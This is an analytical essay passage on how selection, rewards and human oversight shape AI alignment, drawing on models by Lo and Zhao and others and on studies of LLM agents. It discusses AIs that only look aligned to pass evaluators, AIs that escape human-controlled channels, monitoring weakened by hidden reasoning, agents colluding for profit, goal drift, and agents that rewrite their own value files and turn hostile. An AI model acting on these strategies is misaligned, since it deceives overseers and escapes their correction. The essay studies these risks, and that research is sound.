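Restarting helpful AIs rewards helpfulness less if people also restart unhelpful ones by mistake. If they restart a fifth of the unhelpful AIs, the best share of helpful ones falls to 17.5%. If they restart more than about 31%, it falls to zero. The incentive also weakens if AIs can restart themselves. Lo and Zhao prove that their model has a limit for each effect when restarting AIs is the only help that people give. Below a certain accuracy, selection favours no helpfulness, even in AIs that can't recover without people. It also favours none once AIs can recover well enough on their own, even if people make no mistakes.

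Lo and Zhao's result therefore supports part of Hendrycks's argument. AIs that no longer need people's help have no reason to earn it, but while AIs still need it, people can influence which AIs spread. Even that influence may not last, because working out which AIs deserve help takes effort, and people who leave the work to others share the benefits. If too few people check, fewer AIs are helpful, and the people still checking have less reason to continue.

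## Disagreement over what dominant actors gain

People can influence which AIs spread because AIs still depend on them. This makes people a dominant actor, meaning an agent, firm, state or species strong enough to set the terms on which others deal with it. A dominant actor seems to have an advantage, since others have reason to adopt goals that suit it while it keeps its own. Miller and colleagues expect an AI far stronger than everything around it to have this advantage. In the example of the two firms, the one that could commit first earned 18, while its rival earned 9.

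But a dominant actor's strength gets it only what it can take or order others to provide. Suppose the manufacturer in the opening example is so large that its suppliers have no other customers. It can dictate the price of parts, but it can't order a supplier to hand over a design if it doesn't know the design exists. A supplier that expects nothing in return will keep the design quiet. The manufacturer's size makes suppliers even less willing to share, because nobody could punish it for breaking a promise to pay. A dominant actor therefore escapes the pressure only to the extent that it can do without others' willing help.

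### Why the stronger side may stop cooperating

The prospect of dealing again can make even selfish agents cooperate, but it may not work on the stronger side. Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, studied pairs of players who may meet many times. In each round, a player can pay a cost c to help its partner. Help from the stronger player is worth (1 + α)b and help from the weaker player is worth (1 − α)b, so α measures how unequal they are. After each round they meet again with probability w. Each player either always defects or starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. Cooperation between them is stable only if

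w > c / ((1 − α)b)

When b = 1 and c = 0.4, two equals can keep cooperating if the chance of another round is above 40%. When α is 0.5, the chance has to be above 80%, and when α is 0.6 or more, cooperation is never stable. The stronger player is the one that stops cooperating, because it receives so little help that it has little to lose. When α is 0.5, the weaker player would keep cooperating at any chance above about 27%.

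Colnaghi and colleagues also let players change roles and base their behaviour on who was stronger. This ability rarely gave players an advantage in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it did in the Snowdrift game, where two people are stuck behind a snowdrift and either can clear the road alone. When players were unlikely to meet again, the best strategy was to cooperate with equals and stronger players but leave the work to weaker ones. With α at 0.5 and the same costs and benefits, the stronger player gets 0.5 by leaving the work to its partner and only 0.1 by sharing it. The weaker player still clears the road, because it gets 0.7 by working alone and nothing if the road stays blocked.

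Power in this model means giving more than one receives, and doesn't include the ability to make threats or set terms. A dominant firm that gets more from its suppliers than it gives them would therefore count as the weaker player and would have strong reason to keep cooperating. The result fits a very capable AI better, if people value its help but have little to offer in return.

### Paying for goals instead of conduct

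A dominant actor that wants something from others can reward the conduct it wants, or it can reward only those who adopt a particular goal, as the kidnapper did with the paperclip maximiser. Rewarding goals may take fewer resources when conduct is hard to monitor.

Suppose a dominant supplier deals repeatedly with a buyer that can gain 2 by leaking a design. The supplier offers a bonus for each deal, which the buyer loses if the supplier detects a leak. To deter leaks, the bonus must be at least 4 if the supplier detects half of them, and at least 20 if it detects a tenth. A buyer that cared about the supplier would need neither a bonus nor monitoring. At the higher detection rate, a single payment of 20 to change the buyer's goals would therefore save the supplier 4 per deal and recover its cost after five deals. The new goal would also discourage harms that the bonus doesn't cover, and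 it could last after the supplier stopped paying.

The payment also attracts buyers that only pretend to change. If half the buyers that take it are pretending, the supplier pays 40 for each real change, or ten deals' worth of bonuses, and the pretenders keep leaking designs.

A buyer that really does rewrite its goals for one supplier may rewrite them again for the next bidder. If there is a one in four chance of this after each deal, a payment of 20 secures four honest deals on average, or 5 per deal, which is more than the bonus of 4. A dominant actor faces this problem less than others do because few rivals can outbid it. But rivals will appear if its position weakens, which is when it would most want the goals it paid for to last.

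People are in an unusual position because they build AI systems and can try to choose the systems' goals directly. But they can observe and reward mostly the systems' behavior.

### What people can buy with rewards and repairs

In Lo and Zhao's model of shared failures, people are a dominant actor that rewards conduct. An AI counts as aligned if it provides a service to people, whatever its goals are. Each copy in a family of AIs either provides the service or uses all its resources to spread. In a normal cycle of training and deployment, providing the service takes up a share c of the resources that the copy could have used to make new copies. With probability p, a shared failure shuts the family down instead.

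People restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-serving one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. In normal cycles they can also give rewards with the same accuracy. A reward is worth a share B of what a self-serving copy produces.

Let r = 2s − 1, the difference between the two probabilities. On average an aligned copy then earns rB more in rewards than a self-serving one. Selection favours full alignment, with every copy providing the service, if people target better than chance and

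rB ≥ c

Suppose the service uses 5% of a copy's resources. If people target rewards perfectly, a reward of 5% is enough. At 90% accuracy, r is 0.8 and the reward has to be 6.25%, because some rewards go to self-serving copies. If people choose at random, r is zero and no reward is large enough.

When rewards don't cover the cost, selection can still favour some alignment as insurance. Let H be the capacity of people to restore a copy and A the family's own capacity to do so. The share of aligned copies that selection favours is

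p(1 + (1 − s)B) / (c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s) / r − (1 − p)(A/H) / r

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is the value of the insurance, which is higher when failures are common and the service is cheap. Leakage is the loss of incentive when people restore self-serving copies by mistake, and substitution is the loss when AIs can restore themselves.

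Without rewards, the hedge is p/c. With a failure in 2% of cycles and a cost of 5%, the hedge is 0.02/0.05 = 0.40, so under perfect targeting, a family that can't restore itself does best with 40% of its copies aligned. With fewer, it loses too much in a failure, and with more, it grows too slowly between failures. At 90% accuracy, leakage reduces the hedge by 0.98 × 0.1/0.8, or about 0.12. If people target perfectly and AIs have a fifth of people's capacity to restore copies, substitution reduces it by 0.98 × 0.2, or about 0.20.

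| Accuracy of targeting | AIs' restoration capacity, compared with people's | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 40% |
| 90% | none | 28% |
| 100% | one fifth | 20% |
| 90% | one fifth | 3% |

The two problems are worse together because inaccurate targeting also increases the effect of substitution. The aligned share falls to zero if accuracy drops below about 78%, or if AIs acquire about 41% of people's capacity.

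A small reward from people can make the service much more attractive to the family, even if it covers only part of the cost. At 90% accuracy, a reward of 3% covers only about half the cost but raises the aligned share from 28% to 65%.

These figures assume that copies act independently. If all the copies in a family do the same thing in each cycle, the family can't reduce its risk by having a mix of aligned and unaligned copies, and selection favours either full alignment or none. In the example without rewards or self-restoration, full alignment would then require an accuracy above about 92.5%, and 90% would produce no alignment.

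Partial alignment may also not be enough. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned copies raise human population growth, that self-serving copies lower it, and that both effects increase with the number of AIs. If these effects have no upper limit and an aligned copy does twice as much good as a self-serving one does harm, more than a third of copies must be aligned for the human population to keep growing however many AIs there are. The 40% aligned under perfect targeting is above that threshold, but the 28% aligned at 90% accuracy is below it.

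Lo and Zhao sampled 400,000 combinations of failure rates, costs and the other quantities. When people offered only restoration, selection favoured enough alignment in 2.4% of the combinations. When people also gave a 20% reward, this rose to 36%. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, so the percentages aren't forecasts, but the difference between them suggests that people would be unwise to rely on restoration alone.

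### How people could lose their influence

If AIs could spend resources on their own recovery, they might stop getting insurance from people. In the example with perfect targeting, a copy spends 5% of its resources on the service and people restore it in return, so each 1% secures a fifth of that restoration. As soon as 1% spent on the family's own recovery systems secures more than this, selection favours a complete switch. The family then still spends 2% of its resources on insurance, as before, but people get nothing from it.

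Growth in the number of AIs can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of copies, and AIs start with a tenth of people's capacity per copy. The aligned share is then about 30%. Each doubling of the AI population halves people's capacity per copy. The aligned share falls to 20% after the first doubling and below 1% after the second.

People may also stop targeting their help. Suppose some people check AIs perfectly and everyone else restores copies at random. In the example, selection favours any alignment only if more than 55% of people check. If 80% check, overall accuracy is 90% and the aligned share is 28%.

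Lo and Zhao find that checking disappears if everyone shares its benefits equally. It can survive if those who check get more than those who don't, and enough people already check. Suppose checking lowers a person's payoff by 1, and full alignment would give those who check an extra benefit of 5. The tipping point is then about 71% of people checking. The extra benefit is about 1.4 when 80% check, so checking spreads, but only about 0.95 when 70% do, so it declines.

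In the model, checking is a trait that people inherit, so it spreads or declines over human generations. A public body that checked AIs on everyone's behalf could avoid much of this problem as long as people kept funding it, which they might not. In another version of the model, people who keep up skills that don't depend on AI are protected when AI fails. The rarer these failures become, the fewer people keep these skills, and the less able people are to control AIs.

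In this model, AIs that depend completely on people can't drive them to extinction. If the human population shrinks, people restore fewer AIs after each failure, and the harm that AIs do shrinks too. AIs that can grow on their own have no such limit. In one set of 1,000 simulations with such AIs, alignment reached the level people needed within ten human generations in 52% of runs. The runs started identically and differed only in when failures happened to occur. Early failures helped people because they held back the AIs while the human population was still growing.

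### Why harsher penalties can backfire

People can also refuse to run AIs that they judge to be self-serving. Lo and Zhao compare four kinds of AI under such a policy: one remains self-serving, one provides the service, one looks aligned without being so, and one spreads outside the channels that people control. In their example, providing the service reduces an AI's growth by 10%, looking aligned reduces it by 15%, and escaping reduces it by 20%. Evaluators misjudge one AI in ten, and the penalty is the share of its growth that an AI loses when they judge it to be self-serving. The figures below show how fast each kind grows compared with a self-serving AI that nobody penalises.

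| Penalty | Self-serving | Aligned | Looks aligned | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Aligned AIs grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, self-serving AIs grow faster. Above it, aligned AIs lose too much to false accusations, which the imitators have spent resources to avoid. If evaluators made half as many mistakes, aligned AIs would grow fastest at any penalty above about 11%. But if looking aligned took fewer resources than being aligned, no penalty would make aligned AIs grow fastest.

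AIs don't correct a faulty evaluation by trying harder to improve. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), Lo and Zhao model AIs that produce variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If the test measures the wrong thing, trying more variants makes the AIs settle on the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their scores improve. Harris shows that the result can be catastrophic when an AI's success in spreading only partly predicts its usefulness and the harm it can do has no limit.

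Even well-judged control has lasting effects only if people keep rewarding alignment afterwards. If they lift the penalties, give no rewards and restore AIs at random, the ratio of fully aligned AIs to self-serving ones falls to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation, assuming a service cost of 5% and 50 AI cycles per generation. If the penalties had favoured AIs that only looked aligned, those AIs would stop looking aligned at once, because they were self-serving all along.

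The decline can be much slower if people keep targeting their help. In three simulated cases with 50 AI cycles per human generation, the average aligned share stayed at 87% or more during the first generation after control ended. But selection was pushing the share towards values between 20% and 48%, and it typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to them. People who looked at AI behaviour soon after lifting controls could therefore easily conclude that alignment was secure.

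An AI that has come to care about people may go on caring after the rewards end, and may even protect that goal. But if caring slows its growth, AIs that don't care will still outnumber those that do. This weakens one reason for rewarding a change in goals. For the goal to last in the whole population, someone has to keep rewarding it or stop the competition between AIs.

### Can a dominant actor end the competition?

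Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that a dominant actor could prevent such changes in goals. They assume AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by such AIs and gave it the means to defend itself, they argue, the institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They claim that this is feasible but do not say it is likely.

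Past governments lost control when leaders died, supporters rebelled, foreign armies invaded or new technology favoured different values. An institution run by AIs wouldn't depend on mortal leaders or human soldiers. It could store exact copies of its original AIs in many places, and start a fresh copy to judge any difficult decision. It could also let several AIs vote. If each of three AIs has an independent 1% chance of misjudging a case, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Voting helps much less if the AIs share a flaw, since they will make the same mistake.

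An actor with serious rivals has to use the most competitive AIs it can build, even if it doesn't fully understand their goals. A dominant institution could instead use slower AIs that it understood better, and forbid everyone else to build anything stronger. Finnveden and colleagues think it implausible that a new technology would favour other values so strongly that a powerless group could overthrow the institution. They make an exception for alien civilisations, which might be just as powerful as the institution. They are less sure that the AIs' own goals would never drift.

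Such an institution could arise without conquest. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could design AIs to pursue a compromise between them, with enough military power to enforce it. This resembles the alliance between the paperclip and thumbtack maximisers, except that the groups put the shared goal into new agents and needn't change their own goals. The groups could also start with an arrangement meant to last a few decades and use that time to make it more stable.

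The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less confident that anyone could contain competition in this way. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, he distinguished two problems. Some competition, such as an arms race, leaves everyone worse off, and agents that can make binding agreements may be able to avoid it. The harder problem is that some values may win because holding them gives an agent a competitive advantage.

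A common reply is that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works and later use the resources they gain for what they care about. Carlsmith's main counterexample is a locust-like agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even a paperclip maximiser wouldn't copy this, because it wants to have something left to make paperclips from. Other agents also can't bargain with the locust to slow down, because it wants nothing else they could offer.

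Carlsmith lists less exotic disadvantages too. Good agents may refuse to lie, may have to protect fragile humans, or may stop to reflect while others act. They may also spend more on ensuring that their successors share their values. If this takes 5% of their growth in each cycle, careless agents that spend nothing on it would catch up from being a thousand times less numerous after about 135 cycles. The careless agents' original values might not survive either, because they don't check what they pass on.

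The institution Finnveden and colleagues describe could avoid the outcome in this example, because it wouldn't let the careless agents grow for 135 cycles. But it would have to find and stop them while it was still far ahead, which is plausible on a single planet under close surveillance but harder once rivals have left for other stars. Finnveden and colleagues therefore expect that a dominant institution might have to prevent unauthorised space travel, at least until it controlled all the resources within reach.

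Rivals matter less if territory in space is easy to defend. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that it is at about 80%, and concludes that leaving locusts alone would lose only about a fifth of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims about war in space. Strong defences also protect only what an agent already holds, so they don't help in a race for unclaimed territory, which the same reader lists as another way cautious agents could lose.

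An actor with no outside rivals may still face internal competition. An institution made up of many AIs has to decide which of them to copy and which to give more work, and those decisions favor some AIs over others. Carlsmith wonders whether the actor would have to shut down selection at every level, and what that would mean. He also worries that the power to suppress dangerous values could produce tyranny or permanent stagnation. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned.

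Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that an institution could keep its values if it stays on Earth and is willing to give up economic growth and new technology. It would meet few situations that its original values didn't cover, and its AIs would have little to learn that could change those values. If an actor keeps learning and expanding, its values have more chances to drift and its rivals have more places to grow. A dominant actor could probably keep its values if it stopped changing in other ways, but it is much less clear whether it could do so while growing.

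## What present AI agents show

A partner can reward an agent for its goals only if the partner can see them, and the reward can change those goals only if something in the agent can change. Agents built on language models now write code, trade in simulated markets and post on social networks, so researchers can check whether they meet either condition.

### What a partner can find out

Suppose the manufacturer's buyer is one of these agents. Its behaviour depends on the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its owner's written instructions, and any record of earlier events that the software feeds back to the model. A supplier that wants to know the buyer's goals would ideally know about all three.

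Some developers publish principles for their models, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the models should act and why. A supplier can learn from it what Anthropic was aiming for, but not whether training achieved it. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December post from Anthropic, that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Published principles also describe a model, but two buyers that run on the same model can have very different instructions.

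Under Agent2Agent, a communication standard that Google introduced in 2025, an agent publishes a card with its name, skills and web address. A supplier can use the card to learn what a buying agent can do and how to reach it. The buying agent's owner can add a sentence about its purpose, but the standard does not ensure that the sentence is true.

An agent's public description is a poor guide to which forums it will join on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The agents run on an open-source framework called OpenClaw, and they post, comment and vote in forums much as people do on Reddit. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) used ten weeks of Moltbook data to predict which new forums agents would join. About 63% of active agents had a public description, typically about 33 characters long. Ten suggestions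 based only on an agent's description contained, on average, 0.1% of the new forums it went on to join, compared with 2.3% for ten suggestions based only on popularity. Agents that described themselves as crypto specialists did not reliably appear in the crypto forums.

A supplier would learn more from the owner's instructions. OpenClaw keeps an agent's values and personality in a file called SOUL.md. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Five of them used the same model and differed only in this file. Messages averaged 9 words from the agent told to speak rarely and 261 from the one told to explain things. An agent told to argue used phrases of disagreement three times as often as one with the default file. There was only one agent of each kind, and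 these five started each session with a prompt to follow the file, which probably strengthened its effect. Still, anyone who had read the files could have predicted a good deal about how these agents would behave.

Other agents can't read these files, however. Li and colleagues point out that the files sit on owners' private machines and that Moltbook gives no access to them.

Even a supplier that had the file couldn't be sure what it would produce. When Wilson and colleagues kept the default file and changed the model, average message length ranged from 92 words with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 216 with Claude Opus 4.7. Models may also fail to express the values they are given. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave 1,238 simulated people values taken from an international survey and had them discuss social issues in pairs. With each of the three models tested,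 fewer than half of the simulated people expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations. Instructions to be persuasive multiplied the odds of this failure by between three and five. Atif and colleagues suspect that these instructions led the models to put arguing well ahead of their assigned values.

Past behaviour is easier to see than instructions, but it predicted little in the forum study. A standard method that learned each agent's preferences from its history found 1.5% of the new forums, fewer than the popularity list did. More history didn't help. Among agents with at least 100 recorded interactions, the method found 0.2%, compared with 0.8% for a method that looked only at which forums tend to share members. The test was hard because Li and colleagues left out forums where an agent was already active, which excluded its most settled habits. An agent's choice of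 forum is also weak evidence of whether it would keep a secret. A supplier would learn more from the buyer's record with other suppliers, unless the owner had since changed the model or the instructions.

The most direct approach is to look inside the model. Anthropic has tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and it uses them to monitor its models at work. Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe progress on a related tool that identifies the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The new version is better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

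A list of concepts doesn't show what the buyer's goal is, though. If the idea of a rival supplier shows up while the buyer is reading a design, the buyer may be about to leak the design, or it may be applying a rule against leaking it. A supplier would also need access to the model's internal activity or have to trust a developer's report of it.

Some easier checks are becoming less informative. Lindsey describes growing concern that people will learn less from a model's outputs and written reasoning, because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

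The goals of present AI agents are therefore partly visible, and much more visible to owners and developers than to trading partners. None of this work measures how often a supplier would catch a mimic, so it doesn't show whether present tools would catch mimics at least half the time, the rate the buyer's game required.

### Votes that changed nothing

A reward can change an agent's later behaviour only by changing something that behaviour depends on. For a language-model agent, that means the weights, the text the model reads, or the files its software uses to assemble that text. Studies of how agents respond to one another differ in which of these could change, which explains much of why their results differ.

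Votes on Moltbook are a simple kind of reward from other agents. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, a separate team from the one that studied forum recommendations, tested in February whether votes affected what agents wrote. The site then had about 2.6 million registered agents. The team divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of, for example, ten, and picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. A language tool turned every post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that the team could measure how far apart two sets of posts were. They then looked at how the agent's next ten posts had moved:

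net progress = change in distance from low-scoring posts − change in distance from high-scoring posts

Suppose the distance between an agent's posts and its unpopular ones grows from 0.30 to 0.34, and the distance to its popular ones shrinks from 0.30 to 0.25. Its net progress is 0.04 − (−0.05) = 0.09. Net progress is positive when an agent writes more of what earns approval.

The scores on Moltbook clustered around zero. They looked almost the same when the team shuffled the votes among the posts in each group, which removed any link between approval and content. A second version of the test, based on wording instead of meaning, gave the same result.

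Conversation had no visible effect either. Li and colleagues compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. The agent's writing moved no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day. The most active agents, which had received the most feedback, changed least over time.

The agents' design makes this unsurprising. A vote on Moltbook doesn't retrain the model behind an agent. OpenClaw agents also start each session with no memory beyond what is in their optional memory files, so an agent may have no record of which posts did well. Many owners had probably given their agents no reason to seek votes.

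Votes did help somewhat to predict where agents would go. In the forum study, the popularity list found 5.3% of new forums when it ranked forums by votes, compared with 2.3% when it ranked them by activity. Perhaps the site draws more agents to forums with highly rated posts. Other agents' approval may therefore affect where an agent posts, even if it doesn't affect what the agent writes.

The vote study measured content rather than goals. An agent might switch subjects to pursue the same goal, or acquire a new goal and keep writing about the same things. An average near zero also doesn't rule out a small minority of agents that did respond to votes. Still, it would be odd if approval were changing goals across Moltbook without leading agents to write more of what others approved of.

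### Agents that read their own history

Memory lets an interaction affect later behaviour even when the weights stay fixed. In the study by Atif and colleagues, each simulated person had about six conversations. After each one, the software summarised what had been said and whether the simulated person's stance had changed, and included the summary in later prompts. Another language model then rated the values each simulated person expressed on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values, which put security first, to self-expression.

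The figures below use the stricter of the study's two measures for the first two columns. The instructions assigned traditional and survival values to 10.3% of personas, and moderate positions on both scales to 19.8%.

| Model | Expressed assigned values at first | Drifted later | Traditional and survival at the end | Moderate on both at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 18.4% | 13.0% |
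| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 37.2% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.2% | 6.6% |

Few personas drifted, but the population's mix of values ended up very different from the one in its instructions. With Gemini, the traditional and survival group grew by 27 percentage points, while fewer than 4% of personas drifted. Conversation therefore can't explain most of the distortion, which must have been there from the first conversations and come from the models and their prompts. In a smaller test with 82 personas, removing details such as age, country and religion raised GPT-4o's initial success rate to 71%.

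The drift figures may be somewhat too low. Atif and colleagues compared each persona's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, so a late change counts for less than it would if they had compared the beginning with the end. More importantly, the study is about persuasion rather than reward, because a persona gained nothing by adopting its partner's view. It also measures the values a model expresses while playing a part, which may not be the model's own goals.

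In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, a 2025 conference paper, Arike, Donoway and colleagues put agents under more deliberate pressure. Four models from 2024 each managed a simulated investment fund. Each was instructed to pursue a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in, but also received emails and news articles containing arguments for profit. The drift score compares the agent's investments under this pressure with its investments without it. An agent that put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its goal without pressure, and 60% with it, would score 0.2.

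When the instructions only stated the goal, scores reached 0.25 to 0.37 for agents meant to cut emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 for those meant to make profits. Adding firm instructions to pursue that goal alone greatly reduced the drift. Messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds.

Firm instructions were not enough to prevent drift when an agent had to change course. In another version, the agent first pursued profit as a step towards its main goal, then had to return to cutting emissions. Agents drifted more the longer the first phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right shares in all 240 of its runs, but in the hardest condition it failed to sell many of the wrong ones.

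Arike and colleagues then erased the agents' record of the first phase but left their investments in place. The agents drifted less, and their drift no longer increased with the length of that phase. They seem to have been continuing a pattern they found in their own history, which looks more like a habit than a new final goal.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to asking about goals directly. At the end of each run, the agent had to state the goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a different goal from the one in its instructions, while GPT-4o mini usually did, often mixing the instructed goal with another. Across the four models, what agents said largely matched what they did. This is encouraging for a supplier, who can easily ask an agent about its goal. But these agents had nothing to gain by hiding their goals, and they may have inferred their answers from their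 recent trades. The pressure also came from messages, so again the agents earned nothing by giving in.

### When breaking the rules pays

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, first released in October 2025) tested agents that could profit from colluding. In one experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, each chose whether to collude. Colluders' capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. The others kept what they had. After each of three rounds, all the agents saw what everyone had done and earned. Some agents had received extra training against collusion, which reduced it at first. When collusion needed four agents to succeed, 77% of agents without the extra training colluded, compared with 57% after one kind of training and 36% after another.

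The outcome then depended on how easily collusion succeeded. An agent gains on average from colluding only if the chance of success is above one half. As a simplification, suppose each of the other seven agents independently colludes 57% of the time. An agent that colludes then succeeds about 87% of the time if collusion needs four agents, but only about 36% of the time if it needs six. The same initial willingness to collude therefore leads mostly to gains when four agents are needed and mostly to losses when six are.

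In the experiment, when two or four colluders were enough to succeed, early successes encouraged others, and collusion spread even among agents with the extra training. In one run, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success needed six or all eight, collusion declined, often to almost nothing.

An agent that had always wanted to increase its capital would behave this way as it learned what the others were doing. The extra training gave the agents a bias against collusion, but evidence that collusion was profitable then outweighed it. Their weights stayed fixed throughout the test, so the same agents would return to their original behaviour if their history were cleared, though this may be little help to an owner who never clears it.

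The effect can occur without partners. Han and colleagues also gave single agents a choice between solving problems directly and using a more expensive computing tool. After five rounds of easy problems, which rewarded not using the tool, one trained model's use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy from 59% to 45%.

In a bargaining experiment with eight agents, by contrast, training was effective. Some agents had instructions to push a number up, and the rest had instructions to push it down. They scored one another's proposals, and the scores decided how far the number moved. Agents broke their instructions more often when one side heavily outnumbered the other, but agents trained to stick to their roles rarely broke them during the six rounds. This scoring is closer to a reward from partners than the collusion game is, and the result suggests that the right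 training can protect an agent's assigned role, at least for a short time.

### Partners that take part in training

Rewards can have a larger effect when they change an agent's weights. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) had pairs of agents play simple games repeatedly, both running on Gemma 2, a small Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The researchers retrained one agent, an ordinary learner, after each 20-round episode to increase its own score. They retrained the other, the shaper, only after five episodes, to increase its total score across all five. The shaper could therefore learn how its moves affected what its partner learned.

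In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1 per round each. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper earned 3.96 and its partner 0.10. Early in training the shaper cooperated often. It then cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and finally stopped cooperating almost entirely, by which time the partner had learned to cooperate with it anyway.

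The partner could have earned at least 1 per round by defecting every time. Meeting the shaper left it worse off by the measure its own training was supposed to increase. An agent that evaluated changes to itself by its present goals would have rejected this change, but the partner had no decision to make. The standard argument that rational agents protect their goals therefore gives little reason to expect an agent's goals to stay the same when others can influence it through its training.

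Shaping can also help both sides. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but each can settle for a hare without relying on the other. Ordinary learners usually settled for hares and averaged 1.30 each. With a shaper, both hunted stags and earned 3.96.

The researchers also tried a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the shaper got a bonus for mutual cooperation, which resembles the preference of a conditional cooperator. Every run ended in mutual cooperation, and the ordinary learner's payoff rose from 1 to 2.86. Excluding the bonus, the shaper's payoff must have been about the same. The cooperative shaper therefore did better than two ordinary learners did against each other, but worse than the selfish shaper, which got 3.96. If shapers had spread according to their payoffs, the selfish one would have had the advantage against learners like these.

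It is unclear whether the learner's goal changed. Training rewarded it for its own score throughout, and only its way of playing changed. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested each learner against the partner it had trained with, so they can't say whether it would have kept cooperating with a stranger or in another game. A tendency to cooperate that carried over to both would look more like a goal. The agents could also answer only with a single symbol for each move. Larger models that can talk to each other might be harder to exploit, or better at exploiting others.

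### Agents that can edit their instructions

Some present agents can change themselves more deliberately. According to the default SOUL.md file, an OpenClaw agent is "becoming someone" and its files are its memory. The agent is supposed to read and update these files, and to tell the user if it changes SOUL.md itself. If the owner allows this, the agent can rewrite the text that sets out its values, and every later session will start from the new version.

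This provides the link between rewards and instructions that the vote study lacked. An agent could note in its memory that rude posts get more attention, conclude that it should be ruder, and write that into its file. Because of this risk, Wilson and colleagues did not let their thirteen agents edit SOUL.md. They cite a 2026 blog post by Shambaugh, *An AI agent published a hit piece on me*, for documented cases in which agents with that permission drifted in personality and became hostile. These cases show that self-editing can go wrong, but they don't establish that rewards from other agents were the cause. Wilson and colleagues leave a systematic study to future work.

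An edited file is the closest thing in these studies to self-modification, but it may not amount to a new final goal. The agent may have changed its instructions as a means to something else, such as attention, and its owner can restore the old file. The difference matters most to a partner when following the new instructions no longer serves the agent's final goal. A supplier that rewards a buyer for a considerate SOUL.md, for example, would want to know how the buyer will act if being considerate stops benefiting it.

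None of these studies reproduces the situation in the opening example, where a partner sees an agent's goals and bases its treatment of the agent on them. Moltbook's agents vote on posts, the colluding agents earned money for their choices, and the shaper responded to its partner's moves. The surrogate-goal experiments had no real threatener to respond to the agents' goals. The studies also don't let successful agents multiply at the expense of others, so they provide no direct evidence about selection among competing systems.

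Researchers could now run a more direct test, in which suppliers read buyers' instruction files and share designs only with buyers whose files express concern for suppliers. Some buyers could edit their files, and some could also show suppliers a false copy. Buyers that chose to show a false copy instead of editing the real file would be mimics. If buyers edited the real file, researchers could end the rewards, hide the buyers' conduct from the suppliers and see which buyers still kept the designs confidential.
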